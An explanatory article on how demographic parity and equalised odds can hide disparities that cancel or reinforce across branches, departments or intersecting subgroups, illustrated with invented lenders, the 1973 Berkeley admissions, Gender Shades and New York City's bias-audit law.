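# How demographic parity and equalised odds hide disparities that cancel or reinforce across parts of the data

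## What demographic parity and equalised odds measure

Demographic parity and equalised odds are two statistical tests of fairness for systems that decide who gets, for example, a loan, a job interview or a university place. Demographic parity holds when every protected group receives favourable decisions at the same rate. A protected group is a set of people who share a value of an attribute, such as sex, race or age, on which unequal treatment is suspect. Equalised odds holds when the groups' rates are equal both among people for whom a favourable decision would be correct and among people for whom it would be wrong. Both tests use averages over a whole dataset, and these can be equal across groups even when treatment varies a great deal between parts of the data.

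### One bank, eight numbers

A classifier is a rule that takes facts about a person and returns one of a few answers. A lender's classifier takes facts such as an applicant's income and education, and returns "approve" or "refuse". Usually a computer derives the rule from records of past borrowers. The standard notation is Ŷ for the decision (1 for approve, 0 for refuse), Y for the true outcome (1 if the applicant repays on time, 0 if not) and A for the protected group. The hat on Ŷ marks it as a prediction of Y.

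Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, work through an invented case of a bank with 8,000 old mortgage applications. Experienced workers made 6,000 of them and young workers made 2,000. The bank knows who repaid on time, so it can run a classifier over the old cases and count how often the answer was right. (In the original, a positive answer only sends the application on for a full investigation. Calling it an approval changes none of the arithmetic.)

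| | Experienced workers | Young workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repaid, approved (true positives) | 1,400 | 140 |
| Repaid, refused (false negatives) | 600 | 60 |
| Did not repay, approved (false positives) | 1,200 | 540 |
| Did not repay, refused (true negatives) | 2,800 | 1,260 |
| All applicants | 6,000 | 2,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion table. A group's base rate is the share of its members who repaid on time, which does not depend on the classifier. The base rate is 33% for experienced workers (2,000 of 6,000) and 10% for young workers (200 of 2,000).

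Demographic parity, which many papers call statistical parity, is the condition that

P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) is the same for every group a.

Demographic parity requires the probability of approval, called the selection rate, to be the same for every group. The selection rate is (1,400 + 1,200) / 6,000, or 43.3%, for the experienced workers and (140 + 540) / 2,000, or 34%, for the young workers. The bank therefore misses demographic parity by 9.3 percentage points.

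Equalised odds is the condition that

P(Ŷ=1 | A=a, Y=y) is the same for every group a, both for y=1 and for y=0.

With y=1 the formula gives the true positive rate, the share of good borrowers whom the bank approves. That is 1,400 out of 2,000 for the experienced workers and 140 out of 200 for the young ones, so 70% in both groups. With y=0 it gives the false positive rate, the share of bad borrowers whom the bank approves anyway: 1,200 out of 4,000 and 540 out of 1,800, so 30% in both. The bank satisfies equalised odds exactly. (A weaker condition, equal opportunity, covers the true positive rate alone.)

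The same 8,000 decisions pass one test and fail the other because the groups' base rates differ. A group's selection rate equals its base rate times the true positive rate (TPR), plus the remaining share of the group times the false positive rate (FPR). If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates therefore differ by the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR), which here is 0.233 × 0.4, or 0.093. Bargh and colleagues prove that both conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. A classifier with equal TPR and FPR approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate, so it is no better than random selection at telling them apart.

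The bank could instead insist on demographic parity. In a second version of the example, the true positives are unchanged, but false positives fall to 400 among experienced workers and 460 among young ones. The bank now approves 30% of each group. However, it approves 10% of the experienced workers who will not repay and 25.6% of the young workers who will not, which violates equalised odds.

### How the rates become one score

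Audits rarely report all of these rates. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the user guide to the widely used open-source library Fairlearn, describes how the software turns them into single numbers. The demographic parity difference is the highest selection rate among the groups minus the lowest, and 0 means parity. The demographic parity ratio is the lowest rate divided by the highest, and 1 means parity. For the first version of the bank, these are 0.093 and 0.785. For equalised odds, the software returns the larger of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates, which is 0 for the first version of the bank and 0.156 for the second.

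This step already loses some information. A reader who sees 0.156 cannot tell whether the difference is among good or bad borrowers, which group comes off worse, or how many people the figure is based on. The guide's own demonstration has 18 people in three groups and returns an equalised odds difference of 1.0, the worst possible value. In its data, this score depends on three people: two in one group who wrongly received a positive prediction, and one in another group who correctly did not.

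A well-known threshold for the ratio is the four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The bank's ratio of 0.785 would fall just below this threshold. However, the rule covers hiring and other employment decisions, not mortgages, and according to Fairlearn it has no validity outside that setting. Even in employment cases, a plaintiff must still connect a low ratio to the alleged discrimination, and a ratio above 80% does not prove that the decisions were fair.

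The rule's official standing is also weakening. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026 a Justice Department opinion found the guidelines' framework inconsistent with Title VII, the federal statute against employment discrimination, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives a projected effective date of January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the proposal to the White House for review. Employers would still be liable for practices that disproportionately harm one group, because that liability comes from the statute. Auditors will probably keep quoting the 80% figure for a long time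 whether or not the guidelines are rescinded.

### Where the tests came from and why they spread

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave a general definition of demographic parity, which was already a known concept. Two groups satisfy it "up to bias ε" when the total variation distance between their outcome distributions is at most ε. For a yes-or-no decision, that distance is the absolute difference between the groups' selection rates, the same quantity that Fairlearn reports for two groups.

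They did not offer it as a sufficient test. In one of their examples, a firm deliberately selects unqualified members of a minority so that their failure will justify excluding the minority later. In another, an employer acts without malice but does not know that the most talented members of one group go into engineering and the most talented members of the other go into finance. It recruits only from finance, so it takes weaker candidates from the first group and stronger ones from the second, at identical rates.

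Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalised odds in response to such cases in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They also objected that demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier. If the bank approved exactly those applicants who would repay, its selection rates would be 33% and 10%, which would violate demographic parity by a wide margin. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalised odds, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group.

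The choice of criterion also affects profit. Hardt and colleagues took 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute, and modelled a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers at a given score do not default. A single cutoff for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but among applicants who would not have defaulted, black applicants were much less likely to get a loan than others. Equalised odds kept 80.2% of the maximum profit. Demographic parity kept 69.8% and reversed the disadvantage among non-defaulters instead of removing it.

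Both tests owe much of their appeal to being easy to run. For demographic parity, an auditor needs only each person's group and the decision made about them. An auditor of a lender, for example, doesn't need to know who would have repaid, which the lender does not normally learn about the people it turned away. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, think this is why the test has become common in official practice in the Netherlands. Investigators there have used it to examine checks on student grants and the overrepresentation of minorities in the criminal justice system, and the national human rights institute recommends it for assessing risk profiling. These bodies often check whether a group's share of the people selected matches its share of the population, which is mathematically equivalent to checking whether selection rates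 are equal.

Equalised odds also requires the true outcomes. Hardt and colleagues call the criterion "oblivious" because it depends only on the joint distribution of decision, outcome and group. For two groups, that distribution is the eight cells of the bank's table. An outsider can therefore check a secret credit score without seeing its formula or input data, and software can run the check with a single function call.

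Demographic parity and equalised odds are easy to compute, but they can rest on large assumptions. According to Fairlearn, demographic parity is meaningful only if the data misrepresent the world or the world they represent is unjust. Equalised odds relies on the recorded outcome being a good measure of what matters. "Repaid on time" is a fairly reliable outcome, but "received a good rating from a manager" is much less so, because the ratings may contain the bias the auditor is looking for.

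### What the eight numbers leave out

Oblivious tests also have a limit that better data on outcomes would not remove. Hardt and colleagues show this with two lending scenarios. In one, the best predictive score combines an applicant's financial record with a stand-in for race, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the best score is the applicant's wealth, which differs by race. Many people would object to the first score and tolerate the second. Yet the joint distribution of score, outcome and group is identical in the two scenarios, so any test that uses only those three gives the same result for both. They conclude that such a test cannot prove a score fair or unfair, though a failure is a reason to look closer.

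The eight numbers also omit where each decision was made. If the bank has a dozen branches, shuffling approvals among them changes neither metric as long as the eight totals stay the same. Dwork and colleagues had already warned that parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets. In their example, an advertisement reaches a protected group and everyone else at equal rates, but the advertiser picks people in the group who are likely to want the product and people outside it who are very unlikely to.

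Discussing this precisely takes a few terms. A partition is a division of the data into pieces that do not overlap, such as branches, hospitals or age bands, and each piece is a part. A subgroup is a set of people defined by a combination of attribute values, such as young women. The overall gap is the difference in a rate between two groups over the whole dataset. For selection rates and two groups labelled 0 and 1, it is

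P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=1).

The within-part gap is the same difference inside one part only. If B stands for the branch, the gap at branch b is

P(Ŷ=1 | A=0, B=b) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=1, B=b).

Equalised odds adds Y=y to every condition, so each branch has a gap in true positive rates and a gap in false positive rates. In the first version of the example, the bank has an overall gap of 9.3 points in selection rates and no overall gap in true positive or false positive rates. With a dozen branches, it also has 36 gaps within branches, three for each, and an audit that reports only the two metrics omits them all.

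A second bank could have the same eight numbers in its table, and so match the first exactly on both demographic parity and equalised odds, but still differ from it in other ways.

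## Splitting an overall gap into its parts

A group's approval rate at a bank depends on how each branch treats the group's members and on which branches they apply to. Two banks can have the same overall rate for very different reasons, which an auditor can identify from branch-level figures.

### The formula

From here on, the letters A and B name two protected groups, and s stands for a part, such as a branch. Let r(a,s) be the approval rate of group a in part s, and let w(a,s) be the share of group a's applicants who apply there. Each group's shares add up to 1. The overall approval rate of group a is then

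R(a) = Σ w(a,s) × r(a,s),

where Σ means adding up over all the parts. The overall gap between A and B is

R(A) − R(B) = Σ [w(A,s) × r(A,s) − w(B,s) × r(B,s)].

Each bracket mixes two things. A part may treat the groups differently, and the groups may use that part to different extents. An identity that holds for any four numbers separates them:

w₁r₁ − w₂r₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂) × (r₁ − r₂) + (w₁ − w₂) × ½(r₁ + r₂).

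Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms it, because the cross terms w₁r₂ and w₂r₁ cancel. Using the identity in every part and adding up gives

overall gap = Σ (average weight × within-part gap) + Σ (weight difference × average rate).

The averages are simple averages over the two groups. The sum containing the within-part gaps, called the within-part term, measures how much of the overall gap comes from different treatment of the groups in the same part. The sum containing the weight differences, called the composition term, measures how much comes from the groups being spread differently over the parts. If every part has the same average approval rate, the composition term is zero however differently the groups are spread, because the weight differences add up to zero.

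The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this split in 1955. It can show, for example, how much of the difference between two populations' death rates comes from one population being older. Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, unaware of her work and of each other's, published regression versions for wage gaps in 1973, and some papers now attach all three names to the method. In *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) show that the two approaches give the same result when the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are categories and the regression is an ordinary linear one. Approval rates by branch meet these conditions. Oaxaca and Sierminska also point out that Kitagawa's version needs only rates and shares. An outside auditor can therefore run it on a table of branch totals, even if privacy rules block access to individual files.

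The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends the method to any number of factors and warns against confusing it with regression. Race may strongly predict who is poor, but a change in a country's racial make-up between two years may explain little of the change in its poverty rate. Similarly, which branch an applicant uses can strongly affect their chances but contribute nothing to the composition term if both groups use the branches in the same proportions.

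### A lender with two branches

Suppose a lender has two branches, North and South, and 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. The table shows four versions of this example. All gaps are A's rate minus B's, in percentage points.

| | A's applicants (North/South) | B's applicants (North/South) | North approves (A/B) | South approves (A/B) | Overall (A/B) | Within-part term | Composition term |
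| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancellation | 50/50 | 50/50 | 80% / 40% | 40% / 80% | 60% / 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Composition only | 80/20 | 20/80 | 80% / 80% | 40% / 40% | 72% / 48% | 0 | +24 |
| Reinforcement | 80/20 | 20/80 | 80% / 60% | 40% / 20% | 72% / 28% | +20 | +24 |
| Reversal | 80/20 | 20/80 | 60% / 80% | 20% / 40% | 52% / 48% | −20 | +24 |

In the cancellation version, North favours A by 40 points and South favours B by 40 points. Half of each group applies at each branch, so the within-part term is 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 40 = 0, and the lender satisfies demographic parity exactly. Carey and Wu (2022) say in *The Fairness Field Guide* that statistical fairness measures give guarantees to the "average" member of a group. Here the average member of either group has a 60% chance of approval, although neither group has a 60% approval rate at either branch.

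The zero in the within-part column is therefore not evidence of equal treatment. The term is itself an average, and gaps of opposite sign can offset each other inside it. An auditor who computes the split still has to look at the individual gaps that went into it. (Some researchers measure the same effect in units of information instead of percentage points.)

In the composition-only version, neither branch treats the groups differently. The overall gap is still 24 points and the parity ratio is 0.67, because most of A's applicants go to the lenient branch and most of B's go to the strict one. Someone who had only the overall rates might wrongly suspect a loan officer of bias.

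In the reinforcing case, the spread is the same and A has a 20-point advantage at both branches, so the overall gap is 44 points, more than twice the gap at either branch. Checking each branch separately would reveal the unequal treatment but understate the gap in the groups' overall chances.

The reversal version swaps the two groups' approval rates without changing the spread. Both branches now approve A at a rate 20 points lower than B's, yet A has the higher overall approval rate. An audit based on the overall rates would wrongly identify B as the disadvantaged group.

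### When the cancellation is deliberate

The parts can also be defined by something other than place, such as people's interest in what is being advertised. Dwork and colleagues describe an advertisement that reaches interested members of a protected group and uninterested people outside it. The disparities cancel across a partition that the advertiser chose. They call this "subset targeting" and warn that people can exploit it maliciously in many ways.

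A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose there are 1,000 people in the protected group and 1,000 outside it, and half of each group is interested in the product. The advertiser shows the advertisement to 80% of the interested people and 20% of the uninterested people in the protected group, and reverses these percentages outside it. Exposure is 50% in both groups, so demographic parity holds. But if every interested person who sees the advertisement clicks on it and nobody else does, 400 clicks come from the protected group and only 100 from everyone else.

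A lender could do something similar with branches, product lines or times of year. If it knows that a regulator will check only the overall rate, it can offset a shortfall in one place with extra approvals in another, where they may cost it less.

### Equalised odds can cancel too

The split works for error rates if both the weights and the rates are conditional on the true outcome Y:

P(Ŷ=1 | group a, Y=y) = Σ w(a,s | y) × r(a,s | y).

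For y=1, w(a,s | 1) is the share of group a's good borrowers who apply in part s, and r(a,s | 1) is their true positive rate. For y=0, w(a,s | 0) is the share of group a's bad borrowers who apply in part s, and r(a,s | 0) is their false positive rate. The overall gaps in true and false positive rates each have their own within-part term and composition term.

In the cancellation version, if 25 of the 50 applicants from each group at each branch would repay, the following rates are consistent with the approvals in the earlier table.

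| | North, A | North, B | South, A | South, B | Overall, A | Overall, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True positive rate | 96% | 56% | 56% | 96% | 76% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 64% | 24% | 24% | 64% | 44% | 44% |
| Approval rate | 80% | 40% | 40% | 80% | 60% | 60% |

Both overall error-rate gaps are zero, so this lender passes both equalised odds and demographic parity. Within each branch, both error-rate gaps are 40 points. North refuses one of A's 25 good borrowers and 11 of B's 25. It also approves bad borrowers from A (64%) more often than good borrowers from B (56%). Accurate repayment data did not help reveal these gaps, because the overall error rates are still averaged over branches after borrowers are sorted into good and bad.

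Composition can also break equalised odds when each branch treats both groups alike. Suppose each group's applicants split evenly between the branches, but 80% of A's good borrowers apply in North and 80% of B's apply in South. North approves 90% of good borrowers and South 60%, whatever their group. The overall true positive rates are then 84% for A and 66% for B. An auditor who compared only the number of applicants at each branch would miss the cause, because both groups are spread evenly. Equalised odds depends on how each group's good borrowers and, separately, its bad ones are spread across the branches.

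### Equal in every cell, or equal inside each part

The common claim that a lender "treats the groups equally everywhere" can mean either of two conditions, which have different consequences. A cell is one group in one part of the data.

If every cell has the same approval rate c, each group's overall rate is c times the sum of its weights, which is c because the weights sum to 1. Demographic parity therefore holds however each group is distributed across the cells.

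Equal rates inside each part do not guarantee overall parity if the rates differ from part to part. The composition-only lender is a counterexample. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, prove the same point for people who label data. An annotator may give positive labels to two groups at identical rates for every combination of the other features, and the overall demographic parity gap can still differ from zero because those features are distributed differently in the two groups. They call the overall measure "counter-intuitive" for this reason. Equality inside each part does guarantee overall parity if both groups are spread across the parts in the same way. Otherwise, the composition term must be zero, which happens if the parts that A uses more than B are, on balance, as lenient as the parts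 that B uses more.

Equalised odds divides applicants into those who repaid and those who did not, and requires the groups to have equal approval rates within each part. The bank with 8,000 mortgage applications had no gap within either part, so its 9.3-point gap in approval rates came entirely from the groups' different repayment rates.

Telling branch managers to treat both groups alike will not produce overall parity at the composition-only lender, and requiring overall parity might lead to unequal treatment at every branch. For example, the lender could keep its average rates at 80% in North and 40% in South, and close the gap by approving 68% of A and 92% of B in North, and 28% of A and 52% of B in South. Both overall rates would then be 60%, the same as in the cancellation version, and B would have a 24-point advantage at each branch. The lender could instead reduce the gap by bringing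 the two branches' rates closer together, without treating the groups differently within either branch.

### The Berkeley admissions

The best-known real case is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed 12,763 applications to 101 departments. The university admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44%) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (35%). If women had been admitted at the campus-wide rate, about 277 more would have got in, and chance alone would almost never produce a shortfall that large.

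Departments made most of the decisions, so the researchers looked for the ones responsible for the shortfall of 277 women. They could test 85 departments, since the others had no women applicants or turned nobody away. Four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, a combined shortfall of 26. Six had admitted significantly fewer men than expected, a combined shortfall of 64, so the department results did not explain the overall shortfall of women.

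The gap arose from where people had applied. Women were almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering, and departments that attracted many women tended to be hard for anyone to enter. Bickel and colleagues compare this to a net with two sizes of mesh. Fish of identical size swim towards it. The females all try the small mesh and the males all try the large one, so only males get through.

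They then calculated how many women each department would have admitted if it had admitted women at its overall rate. The total across all 101 departments was about 1,434 women, 60 fewer than the university actually admitted. A difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

The shortfall of 277 women can be split into two parts. At the campus-wide rate, 1,771 women would have been admitted. Accounting for the departments they applied to lowers that number to 1,434, a loss of 337. Treatment within departments raises it to 1,494, a gain of 60. Women were therefore admitted at a lower rate overall even though the average gap within departments favoured them. This calculation assumes that male and female applicants to the same department were equally well qualified, as the researchers did without testing it. It also leaves open whether choice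 of department is a legitimate reason for a gap.

The surplus of 60 is itself a net figure, as Bickel and colleagues note. In 1970 the university admitted only four fewer women than their method predicted, but they warn that a number so close to zero could also result from cancellation between departments. They illustrate this with two invented departments, "machismatics" with 400 male and 200 female applicants, and "social warfare" with 150 male and 450 female applicants. In one version, machismatics admits half of each sex and social warfare admits a third of each. In the other, machismatics admits 250 men and 50 women, and social warfare admits 200 women and no men. Both versions admit 250 men and 250 women in total, so both have the same overall admission rates (45% for men and 38% for women) and a department-adjusted surplus of zero. The difference is visible only in the individual departments,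 which treat the sexes equally in the first version and discriminate flagrantly in opposite directions in the second.

### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, state it for a medical treatment. The treatment has a higher recovery rate than the alternative in every one of K types of patient,

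P(Y=1 | Z=1, U=k) > P(Y=1 | Z=0, U=k) for k = 1, …, K,

where Z=1 means that the patient received the treatment, U is the type of patient and Y=1 means recovery. But over all patients together, it has the lower rate:

P(Y=1 | Z=1) < P(Y=1 | Z=0).

The treatment can do better for every type of patient and still do worse overall because the treated and untreated groups contain different mixes of types, so their overall rates are averages with different weights. If the weights were the same, the treatment would have to do better overall too. When the overall gap is split, the difference in mix gives a composition term that has the opposite sign to the within-part term and is larger in size.

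By this definition, the reversal version of the two-branch lender is a true Simpson's paradox, and Berkeley is a looser case, because some departments admitted men at a higher rate. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, use the name more broadly, for any conclusion that changes with how finely the groups are divided. They list it among the limits of AI fairness that no technical fix can remove, because comparing group averages always discards information.

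*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a language model to be fairer on one attribute makes it less fair on others. The results averaged over all contexts suggested no such harm. When the researchers separated the contexts, they found that fairness deteriorated significantly in ambiguous ones for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

### How the split depends on the weights

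Kitagawa's formula uses the average of the two groups' weights, but this is a choice, and other choices give other answers. The six largest Berkeley departments show how much can depend on it. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give these figures:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
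| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| Total | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

The overall gap, men minus women, is 14.2 points. With average weights, it splits into +17.7 points of composition and −3.5 points within departments, so treatment within departments slightly favoured women. If the within-part gaps have men's weights instead, the split is +21.2 and −7.0. With women's weights, it is +14.2 and almost exactly zero. (The admission rates are rounded, so the last digits are approximate.)

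Most of the disagreement comes from department A, whose admission rate was 20 points higher for women than for men. It received 31% of the men's applications and 6% of the women's, so its gap counts heavily when departments are weighted by men's applications and hardly at all when they are weighted by women's.

Men's weights give the difference between men's actual admission rate and the rate they would have had if each department had admitted them as often as it admitted women. Their rate would have risen from 45% to about 51%. Women's weights compare women's actual rate with the rate they would have had if each department had admitted them as often as it admitted men, and their rate would not have changed. Neither number is a forecast, because a department with a fixed number of places could not have admitted all the extra men.

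Auditors can also give both groups the same outside weights, a method called standardisation. Freedman and colleagues weight each department by its total number of applicants and get admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. The count of 60 extra women at Berkeley uses different weights. It is the sum of the within-department gaps, each multiplied by the department's number of men times its number of women, divided by its total number of applicants.

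Kitagawa also had a version with three terms, which makes the source of the disagreement explicit:

overall gap = Σ w(B,s) × [r(A,s) − r(B,s)] + Σ [w(A,s) − w(B,s)] × r(B,s) + Σ [w(A,s) − w(B,s)] × [r(A,s) − r(B,s)].

For the six departments, with men as A and women as B, the treatment term is 0, the composition term is +21.2 and the joint term is −7.0. Weighting the within-part gaps by men's shares counts the whole joint term as treatment, weighting them by women's shares counts it all as composition, and averaging the two sets of weights splits it equally. The joint term is zero if both groups are distributed across the parts in the same proportions, or if the within-part gap is the same in every part. In the reinforcement version of the lender example, A's advantage is 20 points at both branches, so every choice of weights gives 20 points for treatment and 24 for composition.

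The choice of weights can even change the sign of a term. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, tested this on hospital deaths among intensive-care patients. In each of 139 subsets of the data, they split the difference between men's and women's death rates twice, once with men as the reference group and once with women. At least one of the two terms changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained neural network. Most of these reversals could have been noise, since only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level.

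Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 points higher than women's. With women as the reference, the patients' condition on admission accounted for 2.1 points of this gap. With men as the reference, it accounted for −0.7 points, as if the men had arrived in slightly better condition. Neither the −0.7 nor the total gap was statistically distinguishable from zero, so this example is stronger evidence that the choice of reference can change the sign than that the change matters for these patients.

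Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both directions rather than averaging them, because an average of two numbers with opposite signs hides the difference between them. This is also a fair objection to Kitagawa's formula, as the two-branch lender shows. Suppose, as before, that 80% of A's applicants go to North and 80% of B's to South. North approves 60% of A and 40% of B, and South approves 40% of A and 60% of B. Both groups have an overall approval rate of 56%. With average weights, the within-part term and the composition term are both zero, and the lender appears faultless. With A's weights, the within-part term is +12 points, and with B's it is −12, because each group mostly applies at the branch that favours it. Those who apply at the other branch are 20 points less likely to get a loan than the other group's applicants there.

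## Choosing which subgroups to check

Disparities between branches are easy to check because a lender already keeps its records by branch. But people also differ in several protected attributes at once. An auditor who compares races and then sexes averages over sex in the first comparison and over race in the second.

### Race and sex together

Suppose that half of a population is Black and half is white, that each race is half male and half female, and that a classifier accepts all Black men and white women and no one else. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, but no Black women or white men. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) use this example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* to show that averages for each race and each sex can hide disparities between subgroups defined by both.

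| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An audit by race uses only the last column and an audit by sex uses only the last row, so both show perfect demographic parity. But the acceptance rates of Black and white people differ by 100 percentage points among men, and by 100 points in the opposite direction among women. These gaps cancel as they did at the two-branch lender, with sex in place of branch. If half the people in each of the four subgroups deserve acceptance, the true and false positive rates are also 50% for each race and each sex, so the classifier satisfies equalised odds as well.

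Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can happen without anyone intending it, and they found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data.

The smallest subgroup tends to suffer most. Buyl and De Bie give a version of the example in which darker-skinned women are a minority and have a particularly low rate. If the rates are equal by sex and by skin colour, each of the four subgroups must be above or below the overall rate by the same number of people, which changes the rate more in a smaller subgroup. Twenty missing approvals lower the rate by 5 percentage points among 400 lighter-skinned men and by 50 points among 40 darker-skinned women.

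A US court dealt with a similar problem in 1976 in DeGraffenreid v. General Motors, where five Black women argued that the company's seniority system discriminated against them. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964. When it later laid off workers in a recession, starting with the most recently hired, every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. The court rejected the sex discrimination claim because the company had hired women throughout the years before 1964, even though those women were white. It suggested that the plaintiffs take their race claim to a separate case against the company. It refused to let them combine the two claims, and warned against creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

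The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made the case famous in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), which introduced the term "intersectionality". She argued that the court protected Black women only to the extent that their experience matched that of white women or Black men. A federal appeals court had already taken a similar view in Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association (1980). It held that discrimination against Black women can exist even if an employer treats Black men and white women fairly.

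### Which combination is worst off

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru brought combined categories into the testing of software with *Gender Shades* (2018). They ran three commercial services that guess a person's sex from a photograph on 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's service had these error rates:

| Error rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
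| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lighter skin | 0.3% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| Darker skin | 12.0% | 34.7% | 22.4% |
| Both | 5.6% | 20.3% | 12.1% |

Here the disparities reinforce each other. Separate checks by sex and by skin colour would both have revealed a problem, but the worst figure in either check is 22.4%, and the service was wrong about more than a third of darker-skinned women. (That is also well above what the separate effects of sex and skin colour would add up to.)

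A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the services again in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++, from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, and to 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same subgroup. This suggests that publishing the combined figures put pressure on the companies named, although the comparison can't rule out other reasons for the improvement. Also in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested a different task, searching a database of police photographs for a matching face, and found higher false positive rates for Black women. The error rates for the sex classifiers are now mainly of historical interest, since Microsoft, for one, withdrew its classifier in 2022.

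The people with the most disadvantages do not always do worst. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked five models to score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They assigned race and sex to the résumés at random, so differences in average scores could not come from differences in qualifications. Women got higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, while Black men got lower scores. At a given cutoff score, these biases would change otherwise similar candidates' chances of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

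An auditor who had read about General Motors and checked only Black women would have missed Black men, the subgroup that did worst. A comparison by race alone would have understated the penalty for Black men, because it averages them with Black women. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date. Current ones may be biased in a different direction, which is another reason to check every combination instead of guessing.

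A 3-point gap in hiring rates matters more when the employer is more selective. If it hires 50% of one group and 47% of another, the ratio of the two rates is 0.94, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. If it hires 10% and 7%, the ratio is 0.70, which fails.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless the tool has had a bias audit and the employer has given the required notices (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). The audit must cover race and sex in combination as well as separately. The city uses the federal reporting categories, seven for race or ethnicity and two for sex, which give 14 combinations.

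*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for a tool that selects candidates, the auditor reports each category's selection rate and divides it by the highest rate among the categories to get an "impact ratio". The classifier that accepts only Black men and white women would have a ratio of 1 for each race and each sex, but 0 for Black women and white men, so the published audit would show the disparity. However, the law sets no minimum ratio and requires only that employers publish a summary.

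The rules for tools that give scores are weaker. The auditor reports what share of each category scored above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the employer interviews the 50 with the highest scores. The audit describes who was in the top 500. Two groups can have equal shares of their members in the top 500 but very unequal shares in the top 50. Gerchick and colleagues say one of the main faults of these audits is that their metrics don't match how employers use the tools.

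The city's rules also let an auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the category's selection rate and number of applicants. Some exemption for small categories makes sense because a rate based on four people is nearly meaningless, but a percentage is a poor threshold because the number of people it covers depends on the size of the pool. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, the exemption covers a category of 1,900 people, whose selection rate an auditor could estimate well, while in a pool of 100 it does not cover a category of three.

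Missing data is a bigger problem in practice. Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They concluded that many of the audited tools could violate the four-fifths rule once applicants of unknown race or sex are taken into account. They also cited an earlier study by Wright and colleagues of 386 impact ratios from 13 reports. Of these, 96% were above 0.8, but 20% had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups.

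Most employers have published no audit. The 116 audits cover about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. An employer without an audit is not necessarily breaking the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their tools fall under it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

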